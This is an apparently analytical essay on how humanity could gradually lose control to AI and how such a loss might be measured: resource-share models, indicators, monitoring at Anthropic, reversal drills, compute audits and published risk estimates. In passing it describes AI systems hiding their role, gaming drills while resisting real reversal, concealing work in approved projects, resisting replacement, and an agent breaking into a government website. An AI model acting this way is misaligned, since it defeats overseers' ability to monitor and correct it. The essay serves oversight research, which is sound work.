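0.9 × 1.04^*t* = 0.1 × 1.25^*t*

which gives *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.25 / 1.04), or about 12 years. In the table, the total at the start is 100.

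| Year | Resources people direct | Resources AI directs | People's share | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 6% |
| 5 | 109 | 31 | 78% | 9% |
| 10 | 133 | 93 | 59% | 13% |
| 20 | 197 | 867 | 19% | 21% |
| 30 | 292 | 8,078 | 3.5% | 24% |

People never get poorer in these thirty years. By the end they direct more than three times as much as they did at the start, so surveys could show household income rising every year, but their share of the total falls from 90% to 3.5%.

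Everyone would notice an economy growing at 24% a year, though they might see it as a success. A slower shift toward AI would be harder to notice. If the AI part of the economy grew at only 8% a year, it would take 58 years to become as large as the rest. Total growth would start at 4.4% a year and never exceed 8%, a rate China's economy surpassed for decades.

The column that matters most, people's share, is also the hardest to measure. National accounts record who earns an income and who owns a company, but not who decided what the company should build. If an AI ran a firm that belonged to a pension fund, the accounts would credit the profits to the fund. Even an observer inside the firm might struggle to tell who directs it, because a manager who accepts 99% of an AI's suggestions may be judging each one or approving them by default.

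### Why growth is a poor clock

Some forecasters judge AI progress by world economic output. For example, they might call AI transformative once it makes the world economy grow ten times faster. But anyone hoping to prevent a loss of control has to act before what Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, and output may not start to accelerate until years after that point.

More capable AI could cause both faster growth and a loss of control, but the loss of control could come much sooner. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace shop assistants, but a political faction could afford it as an adviser. Speeding up the whole economy requires companies to design products, build factories and win over customers, while an AI might escape correction just by persuading officials that its safety tests were sound and that the people asking for more are paranoid.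 Many respected people will probably be saying so already. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market, so that AI research raced ahead while economic output hardly changed.

European colonial expansion is a rough precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and the Philippines and dominated the world's oceans. But world output was still growing about as slowly as it had since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone who watched only growth in world output would have missed one of the largest transfers of power in history.

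The example is evidence that power can shift before growth does, but not that the shift can go unnoticed, because the conquered people noticed it. Growth could also change first. In the resource example, growth doubles by year 10, while people still direct more than half of everything. Output is worth tracking, but steady growth would not show that people are still in control.

### When people like what disempowers them

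Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a reason to distrust people's answers if a government asks whether they are happy with the help they get from AI. They studied 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025, looking for ones that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

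In one of their illustrations, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into putting the economy first. Or she might know what she thinks but be short of time, and ask the AI to write her comment for the public consultation. If the comment doesn't match her view, officials will count an opinion she doesn't hold. If most people wrote to their governments this way, a consultation could attract record numbers of responses and be a worse guide than ever to what the public wants.

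Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which an AI might badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which was by far the more common topic. A few conversations also showed signs of actual harm. Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a distorted belief kept believing it.

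Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know what caused the increase, and a change in who leaves ratings could explain it. But if people like the conversations that weaken their judgment, a company that trains its AI on approval could make the problem worse while its satisfaction scores rise.

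Another Claude model did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose test, because the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two helped write "Gradual Disempowerment". Also, a user who lets an AI write a breakup message still has the same say over the economy and the state. The researchers suggest a link between the two: before AI replaces workers, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if those teams express the workers' values badly, more and more of the economy will too. The study doesn't test that link, but someone could repeat its method every year on a random sample, with human raters checking part of it.

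### Noticing slow change

Even an accurate measure of people's share might not alarm anyone if it fell a little each year. Grace Liu and her co-authors tested something similar with climate data, in a study whose final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Their preprint, *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, describes showing 799 people graphs of an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019, and the rest saw only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

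People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph didn't remove the difference.

A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested a reason. About 73% of those who saw the lake data thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, though neither dataset contained one. Liu and colleagues also wrote a statistical model that assumes there was one abrupt change and estimates when it most likely happened. It too pointed more strongly to particular years with the lake data. A slow rise in temperature is easier to mistake for ordinary variation between years than a run of winters without ice.

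Campaigners could report events instead of percentages. For example, they might record each year whether a city's engineers ran the water supply for a day without AI, or whether parliament rejected any law that an AI had drafted. Several years marked "yes" followed by several marked "no" would probably worry people more than a share that fell from 78% to 59%.

This may not help the public much, because the volunteers had an easier task than the public would. Someone had already chosen the right data, put eighty years of it on one graph and told them it was about climate change. Citizens living through a loss of control would first have to suspect that there was something to plot. The effect was also modest, at less than one point out of ten, and the people who saw temperatures were not complacent. The lake graph worked partly by making people see a jump that hadn't happened. An official who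 used the same trick to warn about AI could lose the public's trust when critics pointed that out.

### Following the money

Kulveit and colleagues propose a set of measurements for gradual disempowerment. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content people still create and how many people have close relationships with AI. Political measures could include whether voting still changes what governments do and how complex new laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can understand them. They would also track AI's involvement in lobbying and financial regulation, where power in one area turns into power in another.

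Measures of whether a society is losing control of its future are hard to interpret, because for most of the systems being measured, nobody has an outside standard of what "serving people well" looks like. Laws, for example, were becoming longer and harder to read long before AI could write them. A government could also score better on length and readability by passing short laws and leaving the details to an AI-run agency.

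The table takes five candidate indicators and compares what a loss of control would do to each with more innocent explanations.

| Indicator | If control is slipping | What else could cause it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | It falls towards zero | Foreign competition, weak unions, rising rents | Companies pay salaries for jobs with no influence |
| State revenue from human work | It falls as a share of all revenue | An oil boom, lower taxes on wages | Governments call a tax on AI a payroll tax |
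| Decisions without human review | They become more common and more important | AI gets better at routine work | Staff approve decisions without reading them |
| Success in reversing an AI-run decision | Reversals fail more often or take longer | Bad management, slow courts | Managers test only easy cases |
| Unexplained computing, energy or launch capacity | More of it serves no purpose that people can identify | Secret military projects, poor records | AI systems do their own work inside approved projects |

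Labour's share of US income has long been close to 60%, but some measures of it have fallen gradually since about 2000, well before companies could hand much work to AI. A further fall of five points could have many causes. A fall to 20% would be much harder to explain without AI, but by then workers would already have lost most of their bargaining power, so the evidence would come too late to be of much use.

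Tax revenue from human work may be a better measure, because it reflects how much a government needs its citizens to be productive. In the imaginary country that lived on AI profits, taxes on wages fell from 69% of tax revenue to 7%. Real figures are harder to interpret. Most US federal revenue comes from individual income tax and payroll tax, but the income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. If AI companies made their shareholders very rich, the government could collect more and more individual income tax from people who did no work.

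AI's share of GDP would be even harder to measure. Suppose a bank pays an AI company £1 million a year for a system that replaces staff who cost £10 million a year. The AI company's sales rise by £1 million, and the other £9 million becomes profit for the bank or lower prices for its customers. A statistician who counted only AI sales would record a tenth of the value of the work AI had taken over, and would miss more of AI's influence as it became cheaper.

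### Decisions that nobody checks

AI companies publish some of the best data on delegation, although it mostly concerns their own products. In September 2025, Claims Journal (2025) reported Anthropic's finding that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface followed patterns of automation, often with people delegating the whole task. A high share is to be expected, because companies use such interfaces to automate things. Sorting a million invoices would also add far more to this figure than one decision to close a factory.

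Anthropic now tracks AI's role in its own research, which matters more here because AI systems that do this work help shape their successors. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is one level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but it at least collaborated on over 90% of it.

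To produce the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude studied how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the result, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If the Claude models share a blind spot, it will carry over into the index. An AI with hidden aims could also make its role look smaller than it is. Anthropic could check for much of this with little effort by having people grade a random 400 of the tasks, which would be enough to estimate the true share to within about four percentage points.

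The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed. If many tasks were just short of the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, a small improvement could have moved a quarter of all tasks across it. But the index counts tasks without showing which of them mattered most, so AI could gain a great deal of influence while the percentage barely changed.

Anthropic reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and that they made over a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. That is roughly 220 cases a month, or one for every 4.5 million decisions. Staff also supervise the agents in other ways, and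 most of the decisions were presumably trivial. But AI does nearly all of this checking, so the company depends heavily on its monitors to recognise the few cases a person should see.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could hire more reviewers, slow down or review less, and only reviewing less avoids both extra spending and delay. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to its employees', so outsiders may soon be able to see which option it chooses.

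### Trying to take a decision back

How often people overrule AI is a misleading measure of human control, because a good AI rarely needs overruling. The shipping manager changed only two of the 200 decisions she checked each day, but her power depended on whether the company would have obeyed her if she had changed fifty.

Drills could test whether people can still reverse decisions made by AI. An auditor picks some of these decisions at random, such as a hospital's staffing plan or a loan refusal, and orders the organisation to reverse them. She then records whether the reversal happened, how long it took, and whether the original decision quietly came back the following month. A falling success rate across drills would be fairly direct evidence that people were losing control, whatever the reason.

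She would need to run many of these drills. If 1% of reversals fail, 50 drills have about a 60% chance of finding no failures (0.99^50). With 300 drills, that chance falls to about 5%. She should also include decisions that matter, even though reversing them is expensive, because an AI with no reason to resist an order about a staffing plan might still have a strong reason to resist one about its own replacement.

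These drills would probably be better at revealing gradual disempowerment than a hidden AI. A bureaucracy that has forgotten how to reverse anything can't easily hide that, but an AI that recognises a drill could cooperate and then resist when the attempt is real.

### Machines with no stated purpose

Computers need electricity and rockets are hard to launch in secret, so both leave physical evidence. Arms control has long used such evidence. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Russian missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a nuclear treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and trained experts from either side could check the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system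 will cause harm.

Inspectors could still measure the electricity the AI uses. Suppose a data centre draws 1,000 megawatts and its declared projects account for 970. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, the missing 30 megawatts could power 20,000 chips, enough for a serious secret project. But if the inspectors' estimates can be off by 5%, or about 50 megawatts, they can't tell whether the project exists. It would be better to look for gaps that keep growing or that appear in several places at once.

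Companies can already publish some of the information inspectors would need. Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. But outsiders can't verify this figure, and a label like "safety work" doesn't show what the calculations were for.

In gradual disempowerment, there might be no unexplained electricity use to find. Every data centre would have an owner, a business plan and a tax number. The owners could explain that their machines designed better machines, which other companies wanted for the same purpose. Inspectors would then have to ask whether this chain of purposes ever led back to something a person wanted, which they can't learn from a power meter. A meter would be more useful for catching a hidden AI, which might need unapproved equipment.

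Similarly, radar operators can track a rocket launch, but they can't see what instructions the cargo carries. If the smallest self-copying probes turned out to be possible, one could be light enough to hide inside an ordinary satellite. Governments could count launches and inspect cargo before take-off, which would be far easier to start while rockets still leave from a limited number of sites on Earth.

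### Would society wobble first?

Ecologists have hoped to predict sudden collapses from a pattern called critical slowing down. As a lake or a fish stock approaches a tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small shocks. Its condition in one year then becomes more like its condition the year before, and it fluctuates more. Researchers can look for these signs without knowing where the tipping point is. If human control had a tipping point, the same signs might give a warning.

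The "enrichment paradox" model of lost skills offers a way to test this. In the equations of Park and colleagues, people who still have their skills recover from a brief surge in delegation over a time of roughly

1 / [γ(1 − K)]

where K is the AI's ability compared with an expert's and γ is how readily people switch to whichever is better. If γ is 1 per year, recovery takes 2 years when K is 0.5, nearly 7 years at 0.85 and 20 years at 0.95. So there is some slowing down. But in the simulations, random variation pushes people into dependence at around 0.85, so most of the slowing would come too late to help.

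Analysts would also have trouble detecting this slowing. With one reading a year, the correlation between one year's reading and the next would rise from 0.61 at K = 0.5 to 0.86 at K = 0.85. Even with twenty years of data at each level, their estimate of that increase would typically be off by about 0.2, nearly as much as the increase itself. They would also have to choose the right measure. Near full competence, a shock to skill alone, such as a year of closed schools, fades equally fast in the model however good the AI is. A country that tracked only how exam results recovered after such a shock would therefore see no slowing.

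The resource example has no tipping point, so critical slowing down would give no warning, even with perfect data. People's share falls smoothly because one part of the economy grows faster than the other, and nothing in the arithmetic makes recessions last longer in year 28 than in year 2.

Statistics on resilience might even improve as a society lost control of its future. AI systems that ran a power grid or a bond market well would correct small disturbances within seconds, so an analyst would see smaller fluctuations and faster recoveries. The analyst might reasonably conclude that society was becoming more resilient, and that would be true as long as the AI kept working and people still wanted what it was doing.

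It would make more sense to time how fast people recover control. Every two years, a city could hold a drill in which it switches off the AI that manages its hospitals and records how long staff take to restore normal service by themselves. If they needed two days in 2028, five in 2030 and twelve in 2032, the city would have a warning that didn't depend on any theory of tipping points. The drills might also help staff keep their skills, since skills in Park and colleagues' simulations held up much better when the AI failed from time to time. But a badly planned drill could harm patients, so the city would have to start with services where delay did little harm.

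Someone would also have to pay for all this while nothing seemed wrong. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments will keep moving money and experts from slow problems to visible crises until nobody is left who could recognise the slow ones. In his simulations, measures such as letting people formally contest AI decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 but don't prevent it. The simulations assume the mechanism he is arguing for, so they are weak evidence that this would happen. His proposal for prevention budgets that only a large majority of legislators can change is still worth considering. Such budgets could keep the hospital drills going through a recession, although legislators who had seen every drill succeed might reasonably question the need to keep funding them.

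## How plausible is a loss with no visible break?

Legislators deciding whether to keep paying for hospital drills would want to know how likely an unnoticed loss is. Nobody can give them a reliable number, but they could break the question into smaller ones, some of which are easier to answer.

### Four conditions

For humanity to lose its long-run future without noticing, four things have to happen:

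- A: AI systems gain enough power to decide most of that future, because they seek it or because people hand it over.
- B: People survive and go on living normally.
- C: Nobody recognises the concealment or the drift while there is still time to act.
- D: The result is permanent.

The chance of all four is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

where the bar means "given". P(B | A), for example, is the chance that people live normally if AI has gained that much power.

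The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers six claims about the world by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive; (4) some of them do seek power, causing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about 5%. A year later he raised his estimate to over 10%.

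Small changes in the probability given to each claim can double the product. Six claims that are each 61% likely give about 5%, and six that are each 68% likely give about 10%. The next table applies the method to an unnoticed loss, using made-up estimates from three imaginary people.

| | Sceptic | In between | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gains enough power | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| People survive and live normally | 30% | 50% | 80% |
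| Nobody recognises the loss in time | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| The result is permanent | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| All four | 0.045% | 1.8% | 30% |

The worried person's total is almost 700 times the sceptic's, though their estimates for any one condition differ by at most a factor of 12. In the middle column, the total depends most on whether people would recognise the loss. If they were certain to miss it, the total would rise from 1.8% to 9%.

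These totals give the chance that people permanently lose control without noticing. Whether that would be a catastrophe also depends on how good a future controlled by AI systems would be.

### Where multiplying goes wrong

Carlsmith warns that his probabilities are subjective, that his claims are imprecise, and that arguments with many steps need special care. One problem is that people who are unsure tend to choose middling probabilities, so splitting an argument into more steps can lower the combined probability even though the facts are the same. Four conditions at 60% each give 13%, but splitting each condition in two and giving every part 60% gives less than 2%.

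People can also go wrong by treating the conditions as independent. Suppose AI has gained power and left people alone, and there is an even chance that it is vastly more capable than people. If it is, it has an 80% chance of staying hidden and a 90% chance of making its power permanent. If it is only slightly more capable, those chances are 10% and 20%. The averages are 45% for staying hidden and 55% for permanence, and multiplying them gives about a 25% chance of both. The correct figure is 37%, because the same ability helps with both. If the AI has stayed hidden, the chance of permanence is 82%.

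If control slips away through competition, some of the conditions may work against each other, because strong competition makes it harder for people to take power back but also makes them more likely to run short of something and notice. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", described such a case in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. In his scenario, people enjoy luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy keeps growing, and the frightening part comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce. If machines used 1% of the land and doubled their share every five years, they would need all of it after about 33 years, but half would still be free five years before that.

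In Duvenaud's story, people eventually notice, though perhaps too late. That is easier to believe than a loss nobody ever notices, and it is enough to meet the four conditions.

Carlsmith's figure doesn't estimate either kind of loss, because it includes takeovers that kill everyone and leaves out drift in which no AI seeks power. It could also leave out an AI that quietly influenced the choice of its successors, since that AI might never cause a trillion dollars of measurable damage. Carlsmith focuses on AI that seeks power because other AI wouldn't resist correction, and he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the harm it did. This is a serious objection to the drift story. Its defenders have to argue that competition, or dependence on AI, would stop people from correcting systems that don't resist.

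### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists ways humanity could survive and multiplies the chances that each one fails to estimate the chance that humanity is destroyed. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that give it no reason to destroy us. Or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy us. The paper compares these to slices of Swiss cheese, since humanity is destroyed only if the danger gets through a hole in every slice.

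If each of the four slices has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. With a 90% chance per slice it is 0.01%, with 10% it is about 66%, and with 5% it is about 81%. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% is unreasonable because every slice has serious weaknesses, and they think the risk is at least 5%.

Someone who estimates the risk by listing the steps to one disaster may miss other routes to it and get too low a figure, while someone who lists ways to survive may miss some and get too high a figure. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised the second problem, and in their reply Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, though they doubt it is far too high. Dung's main example of a missing survival story is a world in which well-meaning AI systems keep the others in check. Those systems could also tell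 people what the others were doing, so this matters even more for an unnoticed loss than for an open attack.

But Cappelen and colleagues don't count it as destruction if AI takes political control but leaves people free in their personal lives. In one of their survival stories, AI seizes the Earth and keeps humanity in a kind of wildlife refuge. A comfortable, unnoticed loss would therefore count as survival, and someone could accept their 6.25% figure for destruction while thinking such a loss much more likely.

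Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises a different objection in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). She argues that survival stories overlook Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, which build up as AI spreads through connected institutions. Scientific barriers to superintelligence wouldn't help if much weaker AI in banks, armies and ministries did the damage.

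Vredenburgh compares the build-up of AI risk to a financial crisis. For decades, banks cut the cash they held in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from another, so no bank failed and governments had no failures to prompt them to tighten the rules. Then reserves fell so low that a shock could bring down the whole system. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban on AI research is most likely after an accident, especially a large one that AI clearly caused and that developers couldn't prevent with a small fix. If risk builds up as it did in the banks, there may be no such accident until it is too late. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring and something like the stress tests that central banks use to see how a bank would cope with a sudden shock.

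Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weak AI systems destroyed humanity over hundreds of years, they would count as powerful enough, so the scientific barriers would have failed. This keeps their scheme consistent, but the barriers must then block much weaker systems than most readers will have had in mind. A reader who gave those barriers a 50% chance of holding might now give them 20%, which would raise the total risk from 6.25% to 10%.

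Vredenburgh also doubts that general caution would lead to a ban. Each new use of AI brings a clear benefit and adds very little risk, so no single use looks like the one to refuse. Cappelen and colleagues agree that politics would probably go this way. They argue that an ideal decision-maker would also consider how each year of AI use makes the next year's use harder to reverse, and would stop at some point. Real governments would have to work out where that point was.

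Vredenburgh's argument gives good reason to expect danger to build up without warning. But the financial crisis ended in a crash that everyone noticed, so the argument gives little reason to expect the buildup to end without a visible break.

### Would people put up with it?

People don't always wait for an accident before they object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises "Gradual Disempowerment" and Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He says the feedback in both accounts only makes things worse. For example, companies that profit from AI lobby for weaker rules and then automate more. Feedback could also slow the process if automation led to protests, protests to regulation, and regulation to less automation.

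Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these writers extrapolate from trends in technology and leave out how people interpret those trends. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, if workers blame AI for layoffs, they may organise against it whether or not it was the cause.

People have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hunger strikers in San Francisco and London have demanded an end to AI development, and American screenwriters won rules on its use in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk from AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

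Jedlička imagines society splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or freedom to it. Private life could deepen the split, as some people become attached to AI companions and others rebel against systems that seem to tell them what to do. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths, which makes a smooth worldwide drift less likely.

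He calls the strongest version of this a "social singularity", in which people's expectations of superhuman AI become powerful enough to change how AI develops, perhaps before any such AI exists. A forecast of gradual disempowerment could then help prevent it.

Carlsmith gives other evidence that societies can restrain a technology. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to build fewer reactors, and ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans. But he also gives climate change as an example of a danger that people recognised and still haven't stopped. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and emissions are still a problem.

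Defenders of the gradual story could reply that the Luddites were losing their livelihoods. If AI makes most people richer and the state compensates the rest, people may have far less to protest about. Resistance to automation has also mostly delayed it rather than stopped it. Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automating a whole field, though New Jersey still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol under an old law partly inspired by fear of automation. They add that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another.

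A protest may also succeed without addressing the loss of control. Voters could riot, win a generous income from the state and stop protesting, while AI systems still decide what happens in space. Suppose each decade has a 30% chance of a backlash strong enough to make governments change course. The chance of five decades without one is then about 17% (0.7^5). But if only one backlash in three is about who controls AI, and the rest are about jobs or prices, the chance of five decades without a backlash about control is 59% (0.9^5).

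Duvenaud does expect conflict, although he co-wrote one of the papers that Jedlička criticises. He says politicians will promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but competition will leave them no practical way to do it, and voters will be disappointed every time. If 30% or 40% of people have no work and plenty of time to block roads, governments may feel they have to restrict protest. This could explain why opposition fails, but people would notice something was wrong if their country was locking up demonstrators.

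Reactions to AI in 2026 fit parts of both accounts. Jedlička cites a February poll in which most Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs, and a website that AI industry insiders launched in January to help people poison training data. Australia began an investigation after an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare website. The public is clearly not passive, but these people were responding to job losses and a break-in, which are easy to see. Jedlička also accepts that protests are still too small to stop AI from spreading. Meanwhile, Anthropic was letting Claude lead a fast-growing share of its AI research.

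Jedlička concedes that events could largely follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that governments could suppress a revolt and so strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. He also says that people could lose control for good even while living peacefully with AI. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. His critique is a good reason to give less weight to a drift with no conflict at all. It is a weaker reason to think that people would recognise what they were losing, and it barely addresses an AI that hides its aims.

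### What the published estimates measure

Expert estimates differ partly because they are about different outcomes.

| Whose estimate | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | About 5% in 2021, over 10% in 2022 | By 2070, AI systems that seek power permanently disempower almost everyone, dead or alive |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 0.01% to 81%, depending on assumptions | Within a few thousand years, AI kills all or most people, or leaves them unable to make meaningful choices |
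| Duvenaud | 70–80% | By 2100, almost everything he values has been destroyed |
| Duvenaud, on another view of value | 5–10% | The same, if a thriving world of competing machines would count as a good outcome |
| Nesov | Over 75% | People survive in tolerable conditions but lose power permanently |

None of these estimates is for an unnoticed loss alone. Nesov's comes closest, but it includes open takeovers that leave people alive. The surveys of AI researchers that Cappelen and colleagues cite are about extinction.

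Duvenaud's 70–80% covers both sudden and gradual routes, although the interview was about gradual disempowerment. Wiblin asked him to divide his estimate between the two, and he gave a single figure for both. It would include a future in which someone forces people to become poor-quality digital copies that nobody ever runs. The future he thinks most likely begins with some gradual disempowerment and ends when developers fail to align an AI or a much faster takeover happens. His estimate also depends heavily on values. He lowers it roughly tenfold just by supposing that competing machines could be worth having, without changing his mind about what will happen.

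### Could anyone test it?

Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims were true. But after an unnoticed loss, people could reach 2070 and still not know it had happened. We would expect a peaceful and prosperous 2070 if AI had turned out well, but also if humanity had already lost its future. If someone takes calm as proof that the loss is hidden, and also takes trouble as proof of drift, no evidence could refute the idea.

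The separate conditions are easier to test. Each observation in the table would make an unnoticed loss less likely.

| Observation | Condition it counts against | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls for decades, well short of human ability in research and strategy | AI gains enough power | Weaker systems could still erode human control |
| Auditors reliably find long-term aims that other researchers have planted in ways the auditors don't know about | Nobody recognises a hidden AI | Aims that arise by themselves may look different |
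| Voters make governments take profitable services back from AI, and people still run them decades later | Nobody recognises the drift, or it is permanent | The services may matter little to who holds power |
| Countries stop an unauthorised space launch and keep decisions about other stars open | The result is permanent | People may rely on AI to explain the choices |
| AI systems harm people openly whenever they gain a little by it | People survive and live normally | It would be terrible news, because extinction would become more likely |

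Researchers would have to agree in advance how much each result should change their estimates. Otherwise people who expect an unnoticed loss could explain away every success, and sceptics could treat one popular protest as proof that people will always react in time.

Duvenaud admits that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are still very vague. To test that claim, researchers would have to define what a group wants and work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. One of his co-authors, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

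Duvenaud is also helping to train language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1930. Researchers could ask such a model to predict headlines from 1940 and adjust their methods until its forecasts improved. They would then use the same methods with a current model to predict headlines from 2035. This would test forecasting skill, but the historical data all comes from a world where governments and companies needed human workers. Methods that forecast the 1940s well might be of little use for predicting a world where governments and companies no longer need those workers.

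Headlines also mostly record what people have noticed, so a model could predict them very well and still miss an unnoticed loss. A more useful test would cover slow changes that people understood only later. Researchers could give a model everything published up to 1930, including the greenhouse calculations of 1896, and see whether it picked out global warming as something that would matter a century later.
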